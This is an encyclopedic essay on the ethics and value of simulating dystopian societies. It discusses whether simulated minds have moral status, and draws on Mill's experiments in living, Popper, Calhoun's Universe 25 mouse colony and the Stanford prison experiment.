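# Simulating dystopias and failed ways of life to learn what to avoid

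## What is being proposed, and who could be harmed by it?

Simulating a dystopia means running a computer model of a bad society to learn which institutions and ways of life fail, and ideally why, so that people can avoid them. Social scientists have worked with simple models of societies for decades. A more advanced civilisation could model whole populations in such detail that each inhabitant reasons, worries and makes plans.

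A simulated person is a computed mind detailed enough that it may have experiences of its own. If simulated people can suffer, researchers who simulate a bad society to learn how it harms people would be harming the people in the simulation.

Very little literature addresses this practice directly. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), by the philosopher Bradford Saad, comes closest. It surveys how large social simulations could prevent or cause catastrophes. Anyone judging the practice also has to borrow from work on digital minds, social psychology and the ethics of research on human beings.

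### A constitution tested in advance

Suppose a society is about to adopt a constitution that nobody will be able to amend. Before the vote, its drafters run a simulated population of several million under the draft for three simulated centuries. They then run the same population under variants they expect to go wrong. One lets the head of government dismiss judges, and another lets emergency powers continue indefinitely. If the second variant ends in a police state, the drafters can search the record for the year when the opposition lost any real chance of winning, and check whether their own draft has the same weakness. Unlike historians of a real police state, they can also repeat the run a hundred times with small changes.

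The test is attractive because the choice is permanent, whereas a country with an ordinary constitution can later repeal a mistake. Saad suggests simulating the options before a civilisation decides "once and for all" which long-term future to pursue, to catch drawbacks that planners overlooked and to improve the plans. Saad also proposes simulating populations with different values, because the historical data on how values change are noisy and sparse, and simulations might show which values tend to become permanent. White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, makes the stronger claim that a civilisation like the present one probably needs large, psychologically realistic social simulations to survive the threats it poses to itself.

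Researchers already run very small experiments of this type with agents built on language models. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents share a six-by-six grid for 40 turns and gather wood, stone and gems for two team projects, under rules that the experimenters vary. An overseer eliminates four of the six, and the society fails if all the survivors belong to one team. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing the rules while keeping the same agents and payoffs can alter outcomes about as much as a large difference between model families. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and fish from a common stock under the laws they pass. Self-government raised the survival of intact communities by 22.5 percentage points when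 fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity. These experiments are far smaller than a simulation of millions, but they already use the method of the constitutional trial, which keeps the inhabitants the same and changes the rules.

### Copied people as experimental subjects

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains why experiments on simulated people could work much better than today's social science. Karnofsky's digital people are software minds as conscious as humans. They or their owners can copy them exactly and run them at high speed.

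A digital person who wanted to know whether meditation helps people could make a copy, have the copy meditate for several years at high speed, and look at the result. Because the two start out identical, the comparison would be far cleaner than any that researchers can make now. Researchers who compare meditators with everyone else cannot separate the effect of meditation from the many other differences between the two groups. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but it needs many participants at the same time, costs a lot and usually gives an ambiguous answer. Experimenters could also pay New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago, and any copy who regretted the move could choose to be replaced by another copy of the New York version. Karnofsky expects such experiments to be "smaller, cheaper, and more definitive" than existing ones.

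Karnofsky suggests that the copies might cooperate because they share the original's curiosity, are offered a pleasant retirement in return, or regard the copy and the original as the same person. He hopes the experiments would mainly produce learning if the law protects informed consent, but he foresees "an enormous amount of abuse" if it doesn't, for instance under a rule that whoever owns a server may run anything on it, including copies of anyone. The essay also describes a digital government that reprograms its citizens' environment so that nobody can ever change who holds power. This is close to the outcome the constitution's drafters most need to rule out, which is a reason to take their experiment seriously.

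Consent is harder to get for simulating a constitution than for simulating meditation. A person who copies herself to try meditation knows roughly what the copy will go through, and the copy remembers agreeing. A constitution governs everyone, including the people it imprisons, and children born during the simulation cannot have agreed to it beforehand. An adult copy who remembers volunteering also knows that the secret police are part of an experiment, and may resist them more bravely than a real citizen would. The drafters would then have a reason to remove that memory, which would also leave the volunteer unable to withdraw.

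Even if the inhabitants of a simulated dystopia later approved of it, their approval would not be enough to show that running it was acceptable. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult, because a designer can engineer a mind that consents or make many copies of one unusually compliant individual. They also advise against making minds whose lives will probably be miserable, including minds that would endorse having been made.

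### The Simming Problem

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks called this difficulty the Simming Problem in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). In the novel, advanced civilisations routinely simulate the consequences of a major decision before they take it. Most of these forecasts raise no moral question, because the right equations and good data can predict how a group will react, whether it is a small ruling clique or an entire civilisation. But some questions can only be answered by simulating the individuals themselves, each with a personality, and they react convincingly only if they also hope, suffer and care. Most people in Banks's universe conclude that these individuals have the same claims as the people they are modelled on, beginning with the right to life. The problem is how true to life a simulation may be, given what its makers would then owe to the people inside it.

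Banks describes three responses. A few civilisations, unpopular with the rest, ignore the problem and create and delete whole worlds as they please. Others think it acceptable to switch a simulation off if the end is instant and without warning, since the inhabitants existed only for the simulation's purpose and feel nothing. Most take their responsibilities more seriously and either avoid creating living populations or create them only if they intend to leave the simulation running indefinitely.

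These responses mainly concern how a simulation ends, but in a simulated dystopia, what happens during the run matters at least as much. A painless shutdown does nothing for someone who has already spent thirty years in a labour camp, and a promise to keep a police state running for ever would make things worse. Drafters who accepted the majority's view would have to end the regime but keep the people alive, perhaps by moving them to a decent society once they had collected their data. Banks does not discuss this case. A novel also can't establish how many of the drafters' questions could be answered with equations alone, without simulating individuals.

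### Moral status and mind crime

Whether a simulated person can be a victim depends on whether it has moral status, meaning that its welfare must count for its own sake. Philosophers call such a being a moral patient. In *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares a pyramid of pebbles with a dog. Kicking over the pyramid may wrong the person who built it, but it doesn't matter for the pyramid's own sake. Kicking the dog is wrong even if its owner allows it, because it hurts the dog. If simulated citizens are like the pebbles, the drafters need only worry about wasted computing time and what others might do with the findings. If they are like the dog or its owner, every bad variant has victims.

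In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how human beings react to torture, so it creates simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and tortures them. He considers the experiment horrific if the simulated humans are conscious and suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they have no experiences. The experiment is a small version of a simulated dystopia, since both are meant to find out what people do under conditions that nobody may impose on living people.

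Chalmers holds that any being with the capacity for consciousness has at least some moral status. Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, holds the narrower view that only beings capable of suffering or enjoyment count. Chalmers objects by imagining a conscious creature that never feels pleasure or pain but still pursues science, helps others and wants to go on living. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill this creature to save an hour on the way to work. The disagreement would matter if someone proposed to fill a simulated dystopia with conscious people designed to feel nothing good or bad. Singer's view implies that the simulation would wrong nobody in it, whereas on Chalmers's view the inhabitants would still count and deleting them could be a serious wrong.

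Chalmers also argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original, and so the same moral status. He concludes that it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He suggests that readers who find this absurd imagine that our own world is a simulation, and ask whether its makers could permissibly kill five of us to save one of them. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), disputes the argument's premises about perfect simulation.

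A simulation of a bad society is harmful if it contains moral patients who suffer in it. This would be an instance of what Bostrom calls mind crime, a wrong done to minds inside a computation. The original worry was mostly about accidents. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI trying to predict a man called Fred. The AI may consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about him, including some in which he is unhappy. On this argument, a sufficiently advanced model of a person will itself be a person, though not necessarily the same person as Fred. The AI could therefore create many suffering people, and then erase them when it revised its predictions, without anyone intending it. The drafters of the constitution choose the bad variants because they expect people to fare badly under them, so they could commit the same wrong knowingly.

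Defenders of these simulations might reply that nobody knows whether simulated people feel anything. Bostrom answers with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One hears what might be a knock from inside but can't tell whether it was just the wind, and the other says they should start fumigating. This is reckless, and Bostrom thinks uncertainty about digital minds likewise calls for precautions, especially where they are easy and inexpensive.

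The story supports checking before starting, but it gives less guidance on what to do if the knocking neither stops nor becomes clearer. Exterminators can open the door and look, whereas there is no agreed test for consciousness. Even a nonperson predicate, a proposed test that would certify some programs as definitely not persons, would return "don't know" for the rest. Precautions that sacrifice little may also be scarce in a harmful run, because some of the misery is part of what the researchers want to study.

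Saad gives about a 60% probability that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do, Saad gives about a 40% probability that people will run them on a large scale, meaning thousands of simulations or more, without believing that anyone inside is conscious. Together, these estimates imply roughly a one-in-four chance that people will create conscious minds on a large scale without believing they are doing so. These are one philosopher's judgements, and other philosophers would start from a number near zero.

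### If no computation is conscious

Several philosophers and scientists deny that running a program could produce experience. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation is not an intrinsic physical process, because a voltage in a chip counts as a symbol only if an experiencing agent has divided continuous physical states into a finite set of meaningful ones. Lerchner concludes that computation cannot create a mind, since it already requires one. The argument leaves open whether a non-biological system could be conscious, but holds that any such consciousness would come from the system's physical constitution rather than its program. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth instead ties consciousness to our nature as living organisms. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026)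 states its practical conclusion in its title, and compares a simulated mind to a simulated kidney, which does not filter blood.

The kidney comparison assumes what it needs to prove. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing a simulated hurricane with a simulated calculator. A simulation keeps the abstract pattern of a process but not its physical material. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet because a hurricane needs water and moving air, but a simulated calculator really does add two and two because a calculator needs only the pattern. Whether a simulated mind is a real one depends on which of these consciousness resembles, and that is the point in dispute.

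Nobody has settled whether a simulated person would be conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants that a film of a brain is not conscious, but argues that a physical machine could be if it had the right internal causal organisation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against positions of this type, arguing that they still need a mapmaker to decide which physical systems count as having the relevant organisation. When Chandaria and colleagues fed different assumptions into a model for combining theories with evidence, the probability that current language models are capable of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They say this spread shows how much the assumptions matter, and warn against reading it as a measured range. A detailed simulation of a human brain is a different sort of system from a language model,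 and Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful one would be conscious.

If the sceptics are right, a simulated dystopia has no victims, at least when it runs on a machine whose physical make-up gives no separate reason for concern. The drafters could run the police state as often as they liked to learn how emergency powers spread. But they might not learn what it is like to live there, because nobody would have lived there. A simulated citizen's diary would be a prediction of what a real citizen might write, and only as reliable as the model behind it. If the sceptics are wrong, the diary could be a first-hand account by someone the simulation harmed.

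The drafters have to ask what a failed society could teach them that they do not already know. They also have to ask whether learning it requires victims and, if so, whether the knowledge could be worth the suffering. The third question is what people should be allowed to do with the results. Others will face that question even if the drafters decide against the experiment, since someone less careful may run it anyway.

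## What kinds of lesson can a failed way of life teach?

The best-known argument that people should find out how to live partly by trial is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He reasoned that because people are fallible and most of what they believe is at best half true, it is useful for them to hold different opinions and to try different "experiments of living", letting practice show what each is worth. Mill treated custom as evidence too, because it preserves what earlier people learned. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, and a custom that suits most people may not suit everyone.

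Mill mainly hoped that experimenters would discover better ways to live, but he thought very few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others copied them. This implies that most experiments will at best show that a way of life fails, and ideally why. Mill also required people to experiment at their own risk and not to injure anyone else. Someone who joins a commune can meet both conditions, but a government that founds a police state as an experiment meets neither. Drafters who simulate a police state also meet neither if its inhabitants are moral patients.

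### An experiment on one boy

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) reads Mill's own early life as a failed experiment that tested Jeremy Bentham's theory of what makes a life go well. Mill's father James shared this theory. Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it.

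Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that his teachers tried to use praise and blame to attach pleasure to whatever benefits mankind and pain to whatever harms it. By fifteen he wanted to reform the world and expected to find his happiness in doing so. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He went on working mechanically through the winter and doubted that he could bear it for more than a year. He began to recover when he was moved to tears by a French writer's account of comforting his family, as a boy, after his father's death. Two years later he found pleasures in Wordsworth's poems that did not depend on struggle.

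Anderson counts Mill's breakdown as evidence against Bentham's theory because the theory could neither explain the breakdown nor help to end it. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) quotes the criterion that a theory of the good should give people a self-understanding that they find compelling and that explains and resolves their crisis. A theory that only adds up quantities of pleasure has no place for the special value of recognising beauty or nobility, which Mill turned out to need.

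Schliesser also points out that Mill's father performed the experiment on him. The model case fits badly with Mill's own rule about risk, because a child cannot accept a risk. Mill did allow adults to train the young in the established results of human experience, but Bentham's theory was not yet one of them. Everyone born in a simulated dystopia would likewise be unable to accept the risk beforehand, and the people running it, unlike James Mill, would expect their experiment to go badly.

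### Small mistakes and distant societies

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, made learning from mistakes the basis of politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he recommended "piecemeal" reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time, watches the effects and adjusts. He contrasted this with utopian engineering, which remodels a whole society according to a blueprint. When planners change everything at once, nobody can tell which change had which effect. They also need so much power that they tend to become authoritarian and silence the critics who would have told them what was going wrong.

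Popper wanted reformers to aim at reducing misery and leave happiness to private life. A practical reason he gives in *Utopia and Violence* is that people agree more easily about the worst evils of their society than about an ideal, because the evils already exist and those who suffer from them can describe them. Ideals are known only from the dreams of "poets and prophets", and people can proclaim them but cannot examine them.

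Simulation would weaken some of these objections to large experiments. Researchers could rerun a whole society with a single law changed and read everything its censors suppressed. Popper's moral objection that no generation may be sacrificed for later ones would remain. So would his argument that nobody can forecast the course of history, because it depends partly on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. But he accepted that there may be regularities within a given set of institutions, such as supply and demand within a market. The drafters should therefore hope to learn that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies under certain rules, but should not expect to learn when their own republic will fall.

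Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, gave a different reason for caution in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). His reply to critics (Gaus 2018) explains the model behind it, in which each possible society is a place in a mountain range. A society's altitude represents how just it is, and its distance from the ideal society represents how differently it is arranged. Because institutions interact, the range has many peaks, and a society may have to become less just before it can reach the highest one. Gaus argued that people can judge only nearby societies with any confidence, because these share most of their institutions with a society people already know.

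Confidence in a forecast can fall quickly as more institutions change. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of correctly predicting the effect of changing any one institution. If ten institutions change and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Interactions between institutions would add more ways to be wrong. In an essay published by the Niskanen Center, one writer recalls using a stateless society of maximum liberty as a political guide, and later concluding that such ideals are predictions based on guesswork.

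Dystopias can be as unfamiliar as ideals. The drafters know a good deal about military coups, which have happened many times, and very little about a tyranny that relies on technology nobody has yet built. A simulation would be most valuable in the second case, but its builders would also have the least evidence to check it against.

Critics have questioned how Gaus used the model. Räikkä (2017) argues that people often need not choose between local improvements and more distant goals, because they can pursue both. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, observes that the image of a mountain range has deeply shaped the debate. Before anyone can draw the map, they have to decide what counts as height. The image takes this decision for granted, though it matters a great deal for dystopias.

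### One society, four kinds of lesson

Suppose the drafters are considering a clause that establishes total mutual surveillance. Cameras and microphones cover every street and room, and any resident may search the recordings of any other, including judges and ministers. Supporters expect the clause to end corruption and domestic violence. The drafters simulate eighty years of life under the clause, and it goes badly. There is no standard classification of the lessons they could learn, but it is useful to separate four kinds because they require different evidence.

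A structural lesson is about how institutions survive, decay or fall into the wrong hands. Everyone in the simulated country has the same right to search, but searching takes time and staff. By the thirtieth year the interior ministry employs ten thousand analysts, while most residents only look up their neighbours. Nobody can organise a campaign for repeal, because opponents of repeal watch the first meeting. Without knowing how anyone in the country feels, the drafters can learn that equal access to information need not produce equal power, and that this clause prevents its own repeal.

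A behavioural lesson is about what people do under given conditions. Under camera surveillance, for example, residents may report their neighbours to avoid being reported first, put off seeing a doctor about an embarrassing illness, or develop codes with friends that sound like small talk. Mill thought that public opinion alone could change behaviour in similar ways. He described his contemporaries as living under "a hostile and dreaded censorship", and as asking what people of their position usually do instead of what they would prefer. Cameras would make this censorship far more thorough, but only a trial could show whether people give in to it or learn to ignore it.

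An experiential lesson is about what a way of life is like for those who live it. In a country where anyone can listen to private conversations, for example, the fear might fade within a month and leave a permanent tiredness. Or the worst part might be loneliness, since a secret shared with a friend means little when anyone can hear it. An outsider could correctly predict everything people there do and still be wrong about how it feels to live there.

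An evaluative lesson is about whether informed people who have lived a certain way would reject it. Mill proposed such a test in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he ranked pleasures against each other by the preferences of people who had experienced both. An evaluative lesson can differ from an experiential one. A woman might say that being watched exhausted her but that she would choose it again, because her husband stopped hitting her the day the cameras went in. Someone else might have enjoyed every year but be appalled after leaving by how little he had said.

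The four kinds of lesson also show that "failed" is ambiguous. A society can succeed structurally but fail experientially, lasting for centuries while its members are miserable. It can also collapse within a decade even though its members loved it.

### Can people learn an experience at second hand?

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives the main reason to doubt that people can learn from a way of life they haven't lived. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach a person something that no description could convey. Someone who has never tasted a durian cannot work out the taste from reports. Some experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted it all say they love their new lives, but they are judging with a vampire's preferences. Paul concludes that a person cannot make such a choice rationally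 in the usual way, by imagining what each future would be like and picking the better one.

Growing up under total surveillance might well be transformative in both senses. If so, the drafters could read every diary from the simulated country and still not know what it was like to live there. This is a problem for anyone who defends a harmful run by appealing to its experiential lessons. If words cannot convey the experience, the inhabitants' suffering does not give the drafters the knowledge they wanted. If words can, the drafters should first ask how much they could learn from people who have already lived through something similar, such as prisoners under constant watch or former citizens of police states.

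The defender can still reply that existing witnesses have never lived under total mutual surveillance, so a simulated resident might report something that none of them could. Drafters who took part themselves, or absorbed the memories of a copy that did, would not need to rely on words. But they would face the vampire problem, because they might come back with different values and no longer be reliable advisers to the people who sent them.

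People need less knowledge to avoid a way of life than to imagine it accurately. Someone who has never been tortured can learn from those who have that torture is terrible, and that is enough to justify prohibiting it. Popper relied on this kind of knowledge when he said that people who do not suffer from an evil can learn about it by listening to those who do. Such knowledge is less helpful when a way of life mixes large benefits with large costs. To decide whether safety at home is worth the loss of all privacy, the drafters would need to know how bad the loss is, and they cannot learn that from a stranger's report that it was "hard".

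### Finding out what went wrong

A single failure disproves the claim that an arrangement always works. Showing that the arrangement usually fails takes repeated runs, and one failure does not show which feature caused it.

The second gap arises because any prediction about a society depends on more than one hypothesis. Suppose the drafters believe that mutual surveillance keeps officials honest. They also assume that residents have time to search the recordings and that courts will act on what they find. Together, the three beliefs imply that corruption will fall. If corruption rises, at least one of them is false, but the drafters cannot tell which from the result alone.

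Mill's breakdown shows that one failure can have several possible explanations. He thought the habit of analysis might have worn away feelings that his training had artificially attached to their objects, or that he might have enjoyed some distinction before he had learned to want it. He later decided that people find happiness only when they aim at something else, and that his education had neglected the feelings. Even while recovering, he feared that the flaw was in life itself, and that pleasures would stop pleasing people once reformers had removed everything they struggle against. He also says the breakdown began in a dull mood that anyone may have.

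The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that Mill became critical of Bentham's psychology but never renounced the utilitarian tradition. Anderson blames Bentham's theory of the good itself. Clark's *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life* (2010) uses the same failures to support perfectionism, the view that a good life is one in which a person's capacities develop well. Because what happened to Mill is a single case, it is compatible with all of these interpretations.

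An apparent success can also leave its causes unclear. At New Lanark, a Scottish mill village, the manufacturer Robert Owen improved housing, postponed child labour, set up schools and imposed strict discipline. The village made large profits, and Owen announced that his principles were universal. He did not publish his methods or data, as Schliesser notes, so nobody can tell whether the discipline helped or whether decent houses and schools would have been enough.

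Simulations could separate such causes much better than history can. Researchers could copy the young Mill and raise one copy with poetry and another without the early training in analysis. In the surveillance country, they could each time include or omit cameras in homes, the public right to search, and rewards for reporting offences, which gives eight combinations.

Removing one feature at a time saves effort but can mislead the researchers. Suppose the public right to search and rewards for reporting are each enough to make neighbours denounce one another. Removing only one changes nothing, so the researchers wrongly conclude that neither causes the denunciations. They discover the mistake only when they remove both. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so ten features give 1,024. If the simulated people can suffer,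 every combination that fails harms the people in it.

The drafters cannot learn what to adopt from a failure alone, even one they understand well. If constitutions can differ in twenty features, each present or absent, there are 1,048,576 possible constitutions. If the drafters learn only that one constitution failed, they can cross off one. If they learn that one feature ruins any constitution that contains it, they can cross off half. If the harm comes from two features together, they can cross off a quarter. Knowing the cause therefore lets them rule out far more constitutions than knowing only the outcome, but hundreds of thousands would still remain, and most of those may be bad for other reasons.

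This limitation would have troubled Popper less than most people. He thought the central question of politics was how to design institutions that keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and negative results directly help answer it. They are also useful for drafting a constitution that nobody can amend, because the drafters may have more reason to rule out a permanent disaster than to find the best of several decent options.

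### When the inhabitants do not object

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the government grows children in bottles, fits them for fixed castes and teaches them in their sleep to like their place. A drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. Hardly anyone wants a different life. If the drafters simulated this society, they would find stable institutions, peaceful behaviour, cheerful diaries and overwhelming public approval, so a researcher looking for signs of failure might not find any.

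Adaptive preferences are desires that people have adjusted to fit what is available to them. The surveillance country could develop them without any drug. By the third generation, nobody has ever had a private conversation, and nobody asks for one. Mill described something close to this when he wrote of people so used to conforming that they no longer wish for anything but what is customary. Such approval is not a favourable evaluative lesson, because the people who give it don't know about the alternatives. But telling them may not help if they can no longer see why anyone would want privacy.

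The difficulty is part of an old dispute about whether experiments can test values. *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics* (Rydenfelt 2023) discusses an objection by the bioethicist John Arras to the views of the philosopher John Dewey. Arras's objection is that an experiment can show what kind of society results when people live by certain values, but not that the society is good. Dewey had argued that people also learn from consequences whether their aims were worth having. They can, for example, get what they wanted and discover that they do not want it.

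Dewey's answer fits Mill, who lost interest in his goal when he imagined reaching it, but not the citizens in Huxley's novel, whose rulers have shaped them so that they almost never make this discovery. Observers must then supply their own standard. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known attempt to show that pleasant experience is not a sufficient standard. In Kraut's (2024) account, the machine gives a detached brain any illusion the person chooses, and Nozick argues that we should refuse it because it is better to live our own lives in contact with reality. A reader who agrees can call Huxley's world a failure even though its citizens are content. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, will see less to object to, and no further simulation will settle the disagreement.

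Observers can also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a bad one. According to the Prindle Institute, studying how societies dealt with slavery led Anderson to a model of moral inquiry that combines experiments in living with techniques for removing bias. In the surveillance country, researchers could apply one such technique by letting some people live for ten years with privacy and then ten under surveillance, letting others do the reverse, and then asking both groups to choose. If both groups chose privacy, habit alone could not explain the result. If each group chose the condition it had lived in first, habit could explain the choice, and the researchers would have learned very little about surveillance.

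Huxley's citizens could not take part in this comparison on equal terms. Their conditioning begins before birth, so a citizen who moved to a freer country would still have it. If the researchers removed the conditioning first, they would be asking someone with different desires, and perhaps a different person.

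## What have deliberately built bad societies taught so far?

No researcher has yet simulated a dystopia whose inhabitants clearly suffer, but researchers have built small bad societies with live animals and people and offered the results as general lessons. The best known are a mouse colony that died out in the early 1970s and a mock prison at Stanford University in 1971. About thirty years later, two British psychologists built another mock prison for the BBC and reached a different conclusion about why people accept tyranny.

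### Universe 25

John B. Calhoun, an animal ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, spent most of his career studying crowding. He described his most famous colony, Universe 25, in *Death Squared* (1973). The mice lived in a square pen with sides of 2.57 metres and metal walls they could not climb, so they could not leave as wild mice can. Calhoun tried to remove everything that normally kills wild mice by keeping out predators, controlling the temperature and taking the founders from a breeding colony with strict precautions against disease. The feeders could have supplied about 9,500 mice and the water bottles 6,144, and the 256 nest boxes had room for 3,840.

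Four pairs of mice entered the pen on 9 July 1968. After 104 days of turmoil the females had their first litters, and the population then doubled about every 55 days. Growth slowed sharply on day 315, at 620 mice, and stopped on day 560, at 2,200, or about 330 per square metre of floor. No mouse born after day 600 survived past weaning. By June 1972 only 122 remained, and Distillations magazine reports that the colony was extinct by the following spring. Calhoun noted that this contradicted earlier research, which indicated that some survivors start breeding again when a population shrinks to a few small groups.

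Calhoun blamed a shortage of social roles more than a shortage of space. When growth slowed, the pen held 150 adults in 14 settled groups, and 470 young. In the wild, the young that found no place in a group would have moved away, but in the pen they stayed and fought for places that were already taken. Males that lost gathered in the middle of the floor, where they attacked one another and no longer fled when attacked. The dominant males wore themselves out defending their territories. Nursing females took over the fighting, and began to wound their own young and drive them out too early. Calhoun thought these young never learned to court, mate or raise a litter. He called some of the males "the beautiful ones" because they had no scars. They never approached females or fought, and spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming.

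Two of Calhoun's observations support this explanation. About a fifth of the nest sites were empty even at the peak, so females could have found a quiet place for their litters. Calhoun also killed and examined the members of a smaller colony he had run in parallel, and found that only 18% of 148 females born shortly before it stopped growing had ever conceived. If Calhoun was right, Universe 25 shows that a society with plenty of food and shelter can still fail if it has no place for most of its young and they cannot leave.

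Calhoun used the phrase "behavioral sink" for a specific kind of crowding he had first seen in rats, though people often apply it to the whole collapse. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2009) explains that rats that always ate next to others began to associate food with company, then packed themselves around a few feeders even when this harmed them. In severely overcrowded pens, about 80% of infants died without a behavioral sink and 96% died with one. Calhoun found that he could prevent the sink by rearranging the feeders so that the rats met less often, which means part of the harm came from how he had set up the pens.

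Calhoun ran Universe 25 only once. In the discussion that followed his paper, other scientists suggested that poor sanitation, the colours he used to mark the mice or hormonal changes might have contributed to the colony's collapse. He had no otherwise identical colony with cleaner floors, unmarked mice or an exit, so he could not rule these explanations out by comparison.

### From mice to cities

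Calhoun wanted people to apply his results to themselves. "I shall largely speak of mice," he wrote, "but my thoughts are on man." He called some of his rodents "juvenile delinquents" and others "social dropouts", and he compared the mice to the Ik, a people in Uganda whom an anthropologist had described as extremely cruel. Newspapers, novelists and comic-book writers took up the story during a period of riots and anxiety about population growth. In 1971 a US senator used Calhoun's work to urge the government to consider the problem of population growth. Most people concluded that crowding drives animals mad and will do the same to us.

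Calhoun himself was more hopeful. Ramsden and Adams describe how he once watched low-ranking rats dig a burrow by packing the dirt into a ball and rolling it out, which he had never seen rats do before. He concluded that pressure could make outsiders inventive, and spent much of his later career designing pens in which rodents could cooperate and tolerate higher densities. Few people noticed this work, and he lost his institutional support in the 1980s.

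The psychologist Jonathan Freedman tested the popular lesson about crowding on people. In *From Rodent Utopia to Urban Hell*, Ramsden describes how Freedman gave groups of students tasks in rooms of different sizes, keeping the group size constant. He looked for stress, discomfort, aggression and competitiveness, and reported in 1975 that density had no appreciable negative effect. He proposed instead that crowding intensifies people's existing reactions. Kirkus Reviews summarised the theory as saying that a crowded room can make friendly people friendlier and hostile people more hostile.

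Another psychologist, Andrew Baum, objected that Calhoun's animals had lived in crowded pens for long periods, whereas Freedman's students had only done tasks in a small room. Baum compared college dormitory rooms along a shared corridor with rooms grouped into suites. He found that crowding could harm residents and that a better layout could reduce the harm. Paulus also challenged Freedman in *Density does affect task performance*, which reported three experiments on 236 undergraduates. Larger groups, smaller rooms and less distance between people each worsened performance, although room size affected only the men.

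These results undermine most of the popular lesson. In 1981 Walden and Forsyth reported in *Close Encounters of the Stressful Kind* that later studies had not reliably linked density with negative effects. A later overview chapter, *Crowding*, reports that people who feel crowded for a long time can become demoralised, anxious and depressed, but it also finds that the effects of density vary.

Freedman's experiments did not test Calhoun's own explanation, however, because a student in a small room still has a place in society and knows the experiment will end. Whether people with no role and no way out would fare as badly as the mice is still unknown, and it can't be determined from Universe 25, which studied only mice. Researchers' findings about crowding in people came from studies of students doing puzzles and living in dormitories. The idea for those studies came from the mouse experiments,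 in which thousands of animals died.

### The Stanford prison

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned part of a Stanford basement into a prison. He had advertised in a newspaper for male students, at $15 a day, and selected 24 who seemed psychologically normal. He randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners for two weeks. According to the University of Melbourne, the guards were psychologically torturing the prisoners by the second day. They stripped, hooded and chained them, and denied them food and sleep. Half the prisoners had breakdowns, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment on the sixth day.

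Zimbardo concluded from the Stanford prison experiment that ordinary men given power over others will naturally abuse it, because the situation overwhelms their character. Lawyers and officials later used the study to explain prison riots and the abuse of detainees in the Iraq War.

Random assignment made it unlikely that the guards were crueller than the prisoners to begin with. But it could not separate the effect of being a guard from the effect of what the experimenters told the guards, since the guards experienced both. Before the experiment, Zimbardo had told them they could make the prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless, but not hit them. He also acted as the prison's superintendent while he was supposed to be observing it.

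Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) draws on the experiment's archives and interviews with 15 participants. It concludes that the guards received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners and did not know that they were experimental subjects themselves. Some of the prison's rules came from a smaller mock prison that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had run three months earlier. The paper also found that the data were incomplete and biased, and that the experiment had strong demand characteristics, which are cues that let participants guess what the researchers hope to see.

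In one especially damaging recording from the archive, David Jaffe, a student who played the warden, talks for 18 minutes with John Mark, a guard who was reluctant to join in. Jaffe urges him to be tougher and suggests that the study could help to reform real prisons. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019) argue from this recording that the experimenters led the guards into cruelty by presenting it as a contribution to a good cause. A news article reposted on downes.ca quotes another guard, who "took it as a kind of an improv exercise" and believed he was doing what the researchers wanted. Haslam and Reicher had run the rival BBC study, so they had a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check their interpretation against the recording.

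Zimbardo published a reply in 2018, after the journalist Ben Blum made similar criticisms. He argued that none of the criticisms changed his main conclusion about the power of situations. He said that a real warden would also tell guards to be tough, and that some guards had gone much further than anyone asked. He described the study as a warning about what might happen to any of us, and did not claim that guards always behave this way.

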